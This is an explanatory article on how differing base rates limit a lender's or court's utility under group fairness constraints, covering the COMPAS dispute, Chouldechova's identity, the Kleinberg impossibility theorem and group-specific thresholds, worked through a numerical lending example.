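# How differing base rates limit a decision-maker's utility under group fairness constraints

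## What are base rates, decision-maker utility and group fairness constraints?

Banks, courts and employers regularly make decisions about people without knowing whether an applicant will repay a loan, a defendant will reoffend or a recruit will do the job well. Many now use a statistical model to estimate how likely these outcomes are. A group fairness constraint requires the resulting decisions to equalize some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, across groups that differ in, say, race, sex or age.

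Group fairness constraints would reduce a lender's utility little if the groups were alike, but often they are not. When repayment is more common in one group than in another, a lender who looks only at each applicant's chance of repaying will usually approve the groups at different rates and make different mistakes about them. To equalize the rates, the lender has to make some loans it expects to lose money on, or turn down some that would have been profitable. The size of the loss depends on the constraint, on how much mistakes cost the lender, and on how much the groups differ.

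### Outcomes, scores and base rates

In the standard setting, the decision-maker, here a lender, cannot yet see the outcome Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The lender has a score s for each applicant, the estimated probability that Y = 1 given what the lender knows about that person. It then makes a decision D, which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Each applicant also belongs to a group G, here A or B. Real lenders have more options than yes and no. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) mentions longer loans at lower interest as an option that the literature tends to leave out.

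The base rate of a group is the share of its members with Y = 1, and the base-rate gap is the difference between two groups' base rates. Both depend on how the outcome is defined. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account. By that measure, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans corresponded to a default rate of 18%, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. Lenders also never observe whether the people they refused would have repaid, so a base rate for all applicants is partly a guess.

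In the lending example used from here on, we ignore these problems and assume the scores are correct. Each group has 100 applicants, and each applicant has one of three scores.

| Score | People in A | Of whom repay | People in B | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 59 | 100 | 41 |

The numbers of people who repay are expected numbers, here and later. The base rates are 0.59 and 0.41, a gap of 0.18. A group's score distribution is how its members are spread across the possible scores. The scores in the example have calibration within groups, which means that among the people in a group who receive score s, a fraction s repay. The mean score in each group therefore equals its base rate.

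Scores can be calibrated and still be useless for telling apart applicants in the same group. A lender could give everyone in group A a score of 0.59 and everyone in group B a score of 0.41, and those scores would be calibrated. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) connects this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit by neighbourhood. A bank that scored people on their address alone, ignoring income and credit history, could have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people because of where they live. For calibrated scores, the base rate therefore determines a group's average score but not how well the scores separate people within the group.

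### The utility matrix and the break-even score

A probability does not settle a decision until someone says what the possible results are worth. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general recipe: write down a cost for each combination of prediction and truth, then choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. Work on fairness usually does the same with gains. A yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome has four possible results, so the utility matrix has four entries:

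- u₁₁, the value of a loan that the borrower repays;
- u₁₀, the value of a loan that ends in default;
- u₀₁, the value of refusing someone who would have repaid;
- u₀₀, the value of refusing someone who would have defaulted.

The decision-maker's utility is the average of these values over everyone. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) add two conditions, u₁₁ > u₀₁ and u₀₀ > u₁₀. These only mean that a lender who knew Y would lend to the people who repay and refuse the others.

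Take an applicant with score s. Lending instead of refusing changes the lender's expected utility by

s(u₁₁ − u₀₁) − (1 − s)(u₀₀ − u₁₀).

The first term is what the lender gains if the applicant turns out to be good, times the chance of that, and the second is what it loses if not. The expression rises with s and crosses zero at

s* = (u₀₀ − u₁₀) / (u₁₁ − u₀₁ + u₀₀ − u₁₀).

This is the break-even score. Above it a loan is worth making, below it the lender does better to refuse.

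In the running example, the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan, loses 1.5 on a default, and gets 0 from a refusal. A loan to a person with score s is then worth s − 1.5(1 − s) = 2.5s − 1.5 on average, so the break-even score is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. On average, the lender gains 0.5 on a loan to a person with a score of 0.8, loses 0.25 at a score of 0.5, and loses 1 at a score of 0.2.

The break-even score varies widely with the stakes. Wilms and Heitz use a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5 in their illustration, which puts the break-even score at one third. The lender that Hardt and colleagues imagine breaks even only when 82% of borrowers don't default. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, also count what the bank could earn by using the money elsewhere. If that were 0.1 per loan in the running example, the break-even score would rise from 0.6 to 0.64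 without any change in borrowers' probabilities of repaying.

### Why the best unconstrained rule has one threshold

The lender's total is the sum of 2.5s − 1.5 over everyone who gets a loan. Each person's term is independent of what happens to anyone else, so the lender maximizes the total by including every positive term and leaving out every negative one. This means lending to everyone with a score above 0.6 and nobody below it, regardless of group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* for judges who choose which defendants to detain before trial. They also show that no essentially different rule does as well when the scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

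Under this rule, the lender in the example makes 50 loans in group A and 20 in group B, all to applicants with a score of 0.8. It earns 25 from A and 10 from B, for a total of 35, or 0.175 per applicant. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same threshold is also best for each group separately, so the lender could not earn more from group B by using a different cutoff for it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel list the main assumptions behind the argument. The four values must be the same for everybody. The decision-maker must be risk-neutral and have enough capital for every loan worth making. One decision also must not change the value of another. This last assumption fails if, for instance, refusing a loan to one family member makes it harder for another to repay.

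The scores must also be accurate, and a lender or court may need to know a person's group to make them so. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, does not take sex into account. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A single cutoff on that score therefore holds women and men to different cutoffs on the actual probability of reoffending. The theorem is about the actual probability, so using one threshold for everyone does not mean ignoring group membership.

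### Accuracy is a special case

Many papers on fairness measure the decision-maker's utility by accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out to be correct. Accuracy treats wrongly selecting someone and wrongly rejecting someone as equally bad, which puts the break-even score at 0.5. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) generalizes this with an error measure that gives weight c to wrong selections and 1 − c to wrong rejections. Ordinary error is the case c = 1/2. The lender in the running example has c = 0.6.

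Two lending rules can be equally accurate but earn different amounts. Under the lender's best rule, 14 of the 70 borrowers default, and 44 of the 130 people refused would have repaid. That makes 58 mistakes in 200 decisions, an accuracy of 71%. If the lender also approves the 60 people at score 0.5, half of them repay and half default. This adds 30 defaults but avoids 30 mistaken refusals, so the lender still makes 58 mistakes. Earnings drop from 35 to 20, however, because each default costs the lender 1.5, while refusing a good applicant costs only the 1 it would have earned.

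Two rules with identical accuracy can thus differ by 43% in utility. A theorem about how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy applies directly to the utility of a decision-maker whose break-even score is 0.5. For other decision-makers, it is at best a rough guide.

### The constraints

Five rates are enough to state the usual constraints. The last two columns give their values when the lender follows its best unconstrained rule.

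| Rate | Meaning | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (SR) | share of the group that gets a loan | P(D=1 ∣ G) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of repayers who get a loan | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, G) | 0.678 | 0.390 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of defaulters who get a loan | P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, G) | 0.244 | 0.068 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of borrowers who repay | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, G) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
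| False omission rate (FOR) | share of refused people who would have repaid | P(Y=1 ∣ D=0, G) | 0.38 | 0.3125 |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, means that the groups have equal selection rates, SR(A) = SR(B). It makes no reference to the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues note that a person might want this, for example, because the outcome data may be worse for one group than for the other, or because the gap in outcomes may itself be the product of an injustice.

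Hardt and colleagues proposed two constraints that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires TPR(A) = TPR(B), so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Equalized odds, or separation, also requires FPR(A) = FPR(B), so the same is true of people who would default. A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy both constraints, since it would approve everyone who would repay and no one who would default. It would satisfy demographic parity only if the base rates were equal.

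The remaining constraints compare outcomes among people who received the same decision. PPV parity, PPV(A) = PPV(B), means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. FOR parity, FOR(A) = FOR(B), means that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate in both groups. Sufficiency requires both. For scores, sufficiency means that the same score corresponds to the same probability of repayment in each group: P(Y=1 ∣ s, G=A) = P(Y=1 ∣ s, G=B).

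The lender's rule breaks nearly all of these. Demographic parity fails by 30 percentage points. Equal opportunity fails because 40 of the 59 repayers in group A get a loan, but only 16 of the 41 in group B do. The lender applies the same cutoff to everyone, but more of B's repayers have scores of 0.5 or 0.2, where the lender cannot tell them from the people who will default. Equalized odds fails on both of its conditions. FOR parity fails because 19 of the 50 people refused in A would have repaid, compared with 25 of the 80 refused in B. Accuracy is 71% in both groups, so a check on accuracy alone would find no disparity.

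PPV parity holds, but only because every borrower has the same score. Suppose a default cost 0.9 instead of 1.5. The break-even score would be 0.9/1.9, about 0.47, so the lender would also approve people with a score of 0.5. PPV would then be 0.6875 in A and 0.62 in B, while FOR would be 0.2 in both. The lower default cost would thus replace PPV parity with FOR parity, even though the applicants and their scores are the same. This illustrates Scantamburlo and colleagues' general argument that fairness in this sense is a property of the whole decision system, not of the prediction model. It also shows that yes-or-no decisions based on calibrated scores do not necessarily satisfy sufficiency. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the main fairness constraints conflict with one another.

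### Fairness loss and the frontier

The fairness loss is the utility of the best unconstrained rule minus the utility of the best rule that satisfies the constraint. It cannot be negative, because the unconstrained lender could also choose any rule that meets the constraint. Refusing everybody satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and earns 0, so the fairness loss for the lender in the example is at most 35 under any of the three. This bound does not apply to FOR parity, because when nobody gets a loan, each group's FOR equals its base rate, and the base rates differ (0.59 and 0.41).

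Some authors report the loss as a fraction of the unconstrained utility. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) takes the worst case of this fraction over all possible populations. The result is an upper bound, so a particular lender may lose a smaller fraction.

The loss depends on which rules the decision-maker may use. In the usual analysis, the decision-maker may set a different cutoff for each group, which the law sometimes forbids, and may approve only a randomly chosen fraction of the people at a given score. A lower-bound threshold selects everyone above a certain score, and an upper-bound threshold selects everyone below one. Wilms and Heitz find that some fairness measures make an upper-bound threshold the best choice, even though a lender using one would approve the lowest-scoring applicants.

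Constraints can also be partly satisfied. Wilms and Heitz measure a rule's unfairness, for example by the absolute difference between the two selection rates, and consider it alongside utility. The frontier is the set of rules for which neither utility nor fairness can be raised without lowering the other. The lender's unconstrained rule is at one end of the frontier, with earnings of 35 and a difference of 0.3. If the lender instead lends to everyone at 0.5 and above, the selection rates are 0.8 and 0.5, so the difference is again 0.3, but the lender earns 20. That rule is not on the frontier, because the lender could earn 15 more without increasing the difference.

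## Why can the main fairness criteria not all hold when base rates differ?

The conflict between fairness criteria became widely known in 2016, through a dispute about the COMPAS risk score. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, recalls that the two sides disagreed about which statistics ought to be equal for Black and white defendants, not about the facts or the data. Researchers soon showed that no realistic score could have satisfied both sides, because the two groups had different base rates.

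### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The dispute began with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. It counted every score above 4 as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants were labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored 4 or lower.

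The predicted outcome here is reoffending, and the "positive" decision is a label that harms the person who gets it. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate (FPR) and a higher true positive rate (TPR), which violates both of the equalities that equalized odds requires.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the label meant about the same thing for both races. Even by ProPublica's count, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with the label reoffended. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

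Unequal error rates matter to defendants if the label leads to harsher treatment. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers a court that gives one sentence to everyone labeled high-risk and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the long and short sentences. With the Broward County error rates and sentences one year apart, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

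### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova also proved that some gap in error rates was unavoidable if the label was to have the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups. The proof needs only counting. Take a group of n people with base rate p. A rule selects np × TPR people who have the outcome and n(1 − p) × FPR people who do not. Among the people it selects, the ratio of those without the outcome to those with it is (1 − PPV)/PPV. So

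(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and therefore

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

The table shows this for the lender's best unconstrained rule and for ProPublica's COMPAS counts. In each row, multiplying p/(1 − p), (1 − PPV)/PPV and TPR gives the FPR, apart from rounding.

| | p | p/(1 − p) | PPV | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, group A | 0.59 | 1.439 | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.678 | 0.244 |
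| Lending, group B | 0.41 | 0.695 | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.068 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.514 | 1.059 | 0.630 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| COMPAS, white defendants | 0.394 | 0.649 | 0.591 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. If the lender found a rule that kept PPV at 0.8 in both groups and also equalized TPR, the FPR in A would still be about twice the FPR in B, because the ratio of their base-rate odds is 1.439/0.695, or 2.07.

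For COMPAS, the FPR of Black defendants was 1.91 times that of white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, the difference in TPR a factor of 1.38, and the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants a factor of 0.85. This arithmetic does not explain why the base rates differ or show whether arrests measure reoffending equally well in both groups.

The COMPAS base rates in the table are also too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced this to a mistake in data processing that left too large a share of reoffenders in the data. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. TPR and FPR hardly change, because each is a rate among people with the same outcome, so the gap in error rates remains. PPV depends on the mix of outcomes, so the PPVs in the table are too high as well.

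The identity allows one exception, when PPV is 1. FPR is then 0 whatever the base rate, so equal error rates and equal PPV are compatible, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) makes explicit. A lender could approve only people who are certain to repay, and approve the same share of repayers in each group, while refusing many others who would have repaid. The lender in the example can't do this because nobody has a score above 0.8.

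### The impossibility theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity is about yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group;
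- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who do not have the outcome.

The argument for calibration is that, without it, a lender could profit from reading the same score differently in A and B. The balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. If B's repayers score lower on average than A's, the scores underrate good applicants more in B.

Scores can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the outcome is perfectly predictable. The proof takes four steps.

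1. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters. Under calibration, the average score of the whole group is p.
2. The same average is also py + (1 − p)x. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).
3. Under the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, then p/(1 − p) differs too, so the equation can hold in both groups only if 1 − y = 0. That makes y = 1 and x = 0.
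4. Scores lie between 0 and 1. An average of 1 among repayers means that every repayer has a score of 1, and an average of 0 among defaulters means that every defaulter has a score of 0. The scores are perfect.

In the running example, repayers have an average score of 0.683 in group A and 0.544 in group B. Defaulters average 0.456 in A and 0.317 in B. Both balance conditions therefore fail, even though the scores are calibrated.

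If the base rates are equal, step 3 no longer constrains the scores. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, but doesn't help the lender choose borrowers. More useful scores may still fail to meet all three. Suppose half the people in each of two groups repay. The lender can divide the first group evenly into scores of 0.8 and 0.2, but knows too little about the second to give anyone in it a score other than 0.5. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but the average score among repayers is 0.68 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

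Approximate fairness does not help much either, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that scores which come close to meeting all three conditions must also come close to one of the two exceptions. Matsui Smola and Smola quantify this for calibrated scores. If the groups' average scores differ by at most d among repayers and by at most d among defaulters, then the average distance between a person's score and their outcome is at most d divided by the base-rate gap. To reduce the differences to 0.01, the lender would need scores that are on average within 0.01/0.18, or about 0.056, of the outcome, but its actual scores are 0.374 away.

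The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced. Raghavan stresses that it therefore applies to judges and loan officers as much as to software.

### Each pair of criteria conflicts

The conflict doesn't need all three criteria at once. Researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that several definitions of fairness were incompatible. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency conflict. Their main tool is the law of total expectation, by which the average for a group is the weighted average for its parts. For a lending decision,

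SR = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where SR is the selection rate.

**Demographic parity and equalized odds.** Equalized odds gives both groups the same TPR and FPR. Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A leaves

SR(A) − SR(B) = (p_A − p_B)(TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity makes the left side zero. Since the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR. The lender then approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as it would if it chose applicants at random. Half of all applicants in the running example repay, so the lender would lose an average of 0.25 per loan. Its best option is to lend to nobody, so the two constraints together cost it the whole 35.

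**Equalized odds and sufficiency.** We can replace each applicant's score with the repayment rate among people who got the same decision, which is the PPV for those approved and the false omission rate (FOR) for those refused. Sufficiency makes the PPV and the FOR the same in both groups, so the new scores are calibrated. Equalized odds makes the average new score the same for A's and B's repayers, and likewise for their defaulters. These are the three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, so the new score must be 1 for every repayer and 0 for every defaulter. Only a lender who can tell repayers and defaulters apart without error can therefore satisfy both criteria, though a lender who used that ability to approve all the defaulters and none of the repayers would also satisfy them. The loophole in Chouldechova's identity is not available here, because a lender who approves only some of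 the certain repayers has equal PPV but unequal FOR across groups.

**Demographic parity and sufficiency.** The average of the new scores is SR × PPV + (1 − SR) × FOR, which equals the group's base rate. If SR, PPV and FOR are the same in A and B, this average can't be 0.59 in one and 0.41 in the other. So no rule can satisfy both criteria, even with perfect foresight.

Demographic parity can hold alongside equal PPV if the FOR is allowed to differ between groups. The lender could approve 20 people with a score of 0.8 in each group, for a selection rate of 0.2 and a PPV of 0.8 in both. It would refuse 30 people in A who have the same score as everyone it approved. The FOR would be 0.54 in A and 0.31 in B, so the groups would differ only among the people refused.

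Equal base rates would remove all three conflicts, but other disparities could remain. Matsui Smola and Smola prove in their main theorem that a rule can pass any finite list of fairness tests of this kind and still fail another, as long as the groups' data differ in some way. Which test matters most is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle.

### Calibration with only one equal error rate

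A lender might avoid the conflict by keeping calibration and dropping one of the balance conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is sometimes possible, but with a serious drawback, since the method deliberately makes one group's scores less accurate. It starts with the best available calibrated scores and leaves those of the group with the higher error rate unchanged. In the other group, it replaces the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, but the group's error rate rises as the lender replaces more of them.

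Suppose better data raised the average score of B's repayers from 0.544 to 0.62, and the lender wanted A's repayers, who now average 0.683, to have the same average. The lender would have to replace the scores of 68% of A's applicants with A's base rate, 0.59. That is just under the break-even score of 0.6, so the lender would refuse all of these applicants, including about two thirds of the A applicants it now approves. The gap between the two groups in defaulters' average scores would also grow, from 0.19 to 0.28.

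The lender cannot achieve even this with the scores it has. Calibrated scores for A must give its repayers an average of at least 0.59, and B's repayers average only 0.544. For the same reason, Pleiss and colleagues could not equalize the average scores of people in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend. They equalized the average scores of high-earning men and women in income data, but the gap between lower-earning men and women grew. A heart disease dataset was the only one where the method changed little, because the weighted errors for middle-aged and older patients were already about equal.

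Pleiss and colleagues are themselves uneasy about the method because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and it chooses at random whose information to discard. They also prove that, if the starting scores are the best available, no other calibrated scores meet the constraint with fewer errors. They suggest that practitioners may do better to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

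### Calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) offers a more promising approach. It requires calibration of the scores the lender sees, but equal error rates only for the decisions the lender makes from them. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because equal error rates at one cutoff do not require equal average scores.

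In the running example, someone could design scores for the lender in the following way. In group A, pick 89.5% of the applicants with a score of 0.8. In group B, pick all the applicants with a score of 0.8 and 59% of those with 0.5. The TPR of this selection is 0.607 in both groups, and the FPR is 0.218. Now tell the lender only a person's group, whether they are in the selection, and how often such people repay:

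| | Score if picked | Score if not picked |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Group B | 0.66 | 0.26 |

These scores are calibrated within groups. A lender with a break-even score of 0.6 approves everyone who was picked and refuses everyone else, so acting in its own interest leads it to satisfy equalized odds. The balance conditions still fail, as they must, because repayers' scores average 0.65 in A and 0.50 in B. Sufficiency also fails, because approved applicants repay more often in A than in B.

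Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a selection can work in this way exactly when, in each group, its PPV is at least the break-even score and its FOR is below it. Otherwise the lender would want to refuse some people who were picked or approve some who were not. This condition can rule out every useful selection. Since no score in A is above 0.8, Chouldechova's identity implies that any rule with equal error rates has a PPV of at most 0.66 in B. If the break-even score were 0.7, the lender would lose money on the people picked in B, and the only rule with equal error rates it would accept is lending to nobody. More informative data about applicants would loosen this limit.

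On COMPAS, where Pleiss and colleagues had failed to reconcile calibration with even one equal average, Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the racial gaps in error rates at a cutoff of 0.54 and kept the scores calibrated. They also used data from an American household survey to simulate a lender predicting whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The best unconstrained rule approved 79.5% of creditworthy people with more than a secondary education and 66.1% of those with less. Equalizing both rates at 72.7% raised the lender's average loss from errors by about 3%, from 0.517 to 0.532, and also requiring calibration did not raise it further. Leaving sensitive features out of the model, a common practice, raised the loss to 0.591 and lowered the approval rates for creditworthy people in the two groups to 60.3% and 51.8%.

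The approach depends on the lender acting only on the scores, a limitation Raghavan also raises. A lender with its own files on applicants might work out which of the people picked in B really have a score of 0.5 and refuse them.

Raghavan describes another proposal, in which software decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. In the example, software could decide on 20 applicants from each group with a score of 0.8, 30 with 0.5 and 20 with 0.2. The two groups then have the same mix of scores, so using the same cutoff for both satisfies every criterion. But the loan officer is left with 30 people from A who all have a score of 0.8 and 30 from B who all have a score of 0.2. The software avoids the conflict only because the officer's cases have a base-rate gap of 0.6.

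### Partial sufficiency and partial separation

A decision-maker may also accept some violation of both sufficiency and separation (equalized odds). Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, measure the violations by mutual information, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. The deviation from separation is the information that scores give about group membership among people with the same outcome. The deviation from sufficiency is the information that group membership gives about the outcome among people with the same score. The two are linked:

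deviation from sufficiency = deviation from separation + I(G;Y) − I(G;S),

where I(G;Y) is the information that group and outcome give about each other, and I(G;S) is the same for group and score. Both deviations can be zero only if the score reveals exactly as much about a person's group as the outcome does.

The lender's scores satisfy sufficiency exactly but deviate from separation by 0.072 bits. If the lender gave everyone the same score, the scores would satisfy separation exactly but deviate from sufficiency by 0.024 bits. Giving real scores to a random half of applicants and the same uninformative score to the rest would halve these deviations, to 0.036 bits for separation and 0.012 for sufficiency. Benger and Ligett prove that the best achievable combinations form a convex curve, which here lies on or below the straight line between the two extremes. Because the curve is convex, a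 small departure from sufficiency can give a relatively large improvement in separation.

This result assumes that the data contain everything that group membership reveals about the outcome. If they don't, full sufficiency may be impossible. For example, a lender that removed group membership and everything correlated with it from its data would have to score groups A and B alike, even though their members repay at different rates.

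The conflict between separation and sufficiency is also less strict when there are more than two outcomes. In an example by Benger and Ligett, each person tosses a coin three times, and one group's coins land heads less often than the other's. The outcome is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the prediction is the number of heads. People with the same sequence get the same prediction, so separation holds. Among people with the same number of heads, every order is equally likely in both groups, so sufficiency holds too. The prediction is still imperfect because it leaves out the order.

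### From impossibility to utility

None of these theorems involves a utility matrix. They establish which criteria can hold together, whatever a default costs the lender, but the lender's loss from satisfying a given combination can vary greatly with that cost. In the example, satisfying both demographic parity and equalized odds costs the lender everything it earns. If the applicants, scores and base rates stayed the same but defaults cost so little that the break-even score fell below 0.2, the lender would want to approve all 200 applicants even without the constraints. Approving everyone satisfies both constraints, so the fairness loss would be zero.

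The theorems also don't determine how much a single constraint reduces utility. The rule that approves 20 people with a score of 0.8 in each group satisfies demographic parity and earns 20, so demographic parity alone costs the lender at most 15 of its 35. Whether another rule with equal selection rates earns more depends on the break-even score and on how scores are distributed within each group.

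## Which rule serves the decision-maker best under equal selection or error rates?

The lender can earn more than 20 under demographic parity. Because the two groups are the same size, every loan in A must be paired with a loan in B. The first 20 pairs each combine two applicants with scores of 0.8, one from each group, and earn 1 per pair. B then has nobody left at 0.8, so the next 30 pairs combine an applicant from A at 0.8 with one from B at 0.5, and earn 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per pair. The 51st pair would combine scores of 0.5 and 0.2 and lose 1.25. The lender therefore stops at 50 loans in each group and earns 27.5, with a fairness loss of 7.5.

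This rule has a different cutoff in each group, so an applicant with a score of 0.5 gets a loan in B but not in A. Separate cutoffs are also best under equal opportunity and under equal false positive rates (FPRs).

### The exchange argument

Hardt and colleagues first show that the lender's best rule under equalized odds, or any other constraint on the approval rates of repayers and defaulters in each group, needs only an applicant's score and group. Given any rule that uses the whole application file, the lender could replace each applicant's file with one drawn at random from people with the same score and group, and apply the rule to that file instead. Because the rest of the file adds no information about repayment once the score and group are known, the swap changes neither the lender's expected earnings nor these approval rates.

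Now suppose that, within one group, the rule refuses some people with a score of 0.8 and approves some with a score of 0.2. The lender can then make a profitable exchange without changing the rate that the constraint equalizes:

- **Demographic parity.** Refuse one person at 0.2 and approve one at 0.8. The number of loans stays the same, and the lender gains 1.5.
- **Equal opportunity.** The expected number of repayers who get a loan has to stay the same. Four people at 0.2 include 0.8 expected repayers, as many as one person at 0.8. Refusing the four and approving the one avoids three expected defaults, a gain of 4.5.
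- **Equal FPRs.** The expected number of defaulters who get a loan has to stay the same. One person at 0.2 brings 0.8 expected defaults, as many as four people at 0.8. Refusing the one and approving the four adds three expected repayments, a gain of 3.

The lender can keep making these exchanges until, within each group, everyone it approves scores at least as high as everyone it refuses. Each group then has a lower-bound threshold. The two thresholds need not be equal, because each exchange takes place within a single group.

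Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved the theorem for demographic parity and equal FPRs. They assume that scores are distributed continuously from 0 to 1, which makes the best rule unique and free of chance. In the running example, many people share a score, so the lender may have to approve a random subset of those at the cutoff. The result also holds when the number of positive decisions is fixed, for instance by jail capacity. If the constraint applies only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as defendants with the same number of prior convictions, the best rule has a separate threshold for each combination of group and prior record.

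Wilms and Heitz give a more general version, in which the lender ranks people by how much a loan earns per unit of the rate the lender must hold fixed. In the example, this ratio is 2.5s − 1.5 for the selection rate, (2.5s − 1.5)/s for the true positive rate (TPR) and (2.5s − 1.5)/(1 − s) for the FPR. All three rise with s, so the highest scores always come first. For some other fairness measures, including equal positive predictive values, the ranking can reverse.

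The theorem also shows which practical methods waste utility. One early proposal replaced applicants' attributes with percentiles within their own group, so that the model treats the top tenth of each group the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that using percentiles gives the best rule under demographic parity only if the lender converts the final scores, not the separate attributes used to compute them.

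### Equal opportunity and equal false positive rates in the example

The lender's unconstrained rule has a TPR of 0.678 in A and 0.390 in B. The lender could close this gap by approving more people in B or fewer in A. Approving people in B with a score of 0.5 costs 0.25 per loan, or 0.5 per additional repayer. Refusing people in A with a score of 0.8 gives up 0.5 per loan, or 0.625 per repayer lost. One percentage point of TPR corresponds to 0.41 repayers in B and 0.59 in A, so closing one point of the gap costs 0.205 in B and 0.369 in A. The lender therefore does best to leave approvals in A unchanged.

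To reach a TPR of 0.678 in B, the lender must approve 27.8 repayers, 11.8 more than the current 16. Half the people with a repayment probability of 0.5 repay, so the lender approves 23.6 of those 30, chosen at random. It then makes 43.6 loans in B and earns 4.1 there instead of 10, for a total of 29.1. A TPR above 0.678 would require unprofitable loans in both groups.

Equal false positive rates work the same way. A's rate is 10/41, or 0.244, so B needs 14.4 approved defaulters instead of 4. The lender approves 20.8 people with a score of 0.5, makes 40.8 loans in B and earns 29.8 in total. On its own, this constraint is more natural where the positive decision is a burden, as in pretrial detention, where it gives people who would not reoffend the same risk of jail whatever their group.

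### What the Lagrange multiplier means

The same rules follow from a standard method for maximizing something under a constraint. Instead of imposing demographic parity, charge the lender a price λ for each unit by which A's selection rate exceeds B's. The lender then maximizes

U − λ[SR(A) − SR(B)],

where U is its total earnings. One more loan in A raises SR(A) by 1/100, so a loan there is now worth 2.5s − 1.5 − λ/100. A loan in B is worth 2.5s − 1.5 + λ/100. The lender approves everyone for whom this value is positive:

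- in A, if s > 0.6 + λ/250;
- in B, if s > 0.6 − λ/250.

The last step is to find a λ that equalizes the selection rates. At λ = 25, the cutoffs are 0.7 and 0.5. The lender is then indifferent about the 30 people in B who score exactly 0.5, and demographic parity requires it to approve them all.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the utility the lender loses per unit of reduction in the gap between the groups' selection rates. If the rates could differ by one percentage point, the lender would drop one loan to a B applicant with a score of 0.5 and avoid a loss of 0.25, so λ is 25 per full unit. The unconstrained rule produces a gap of 30 points, so closing it causes a fairness loss of 30 × 0.25 = 7.5. The loss per point is constant here only because everyone the lender adds has the same score.

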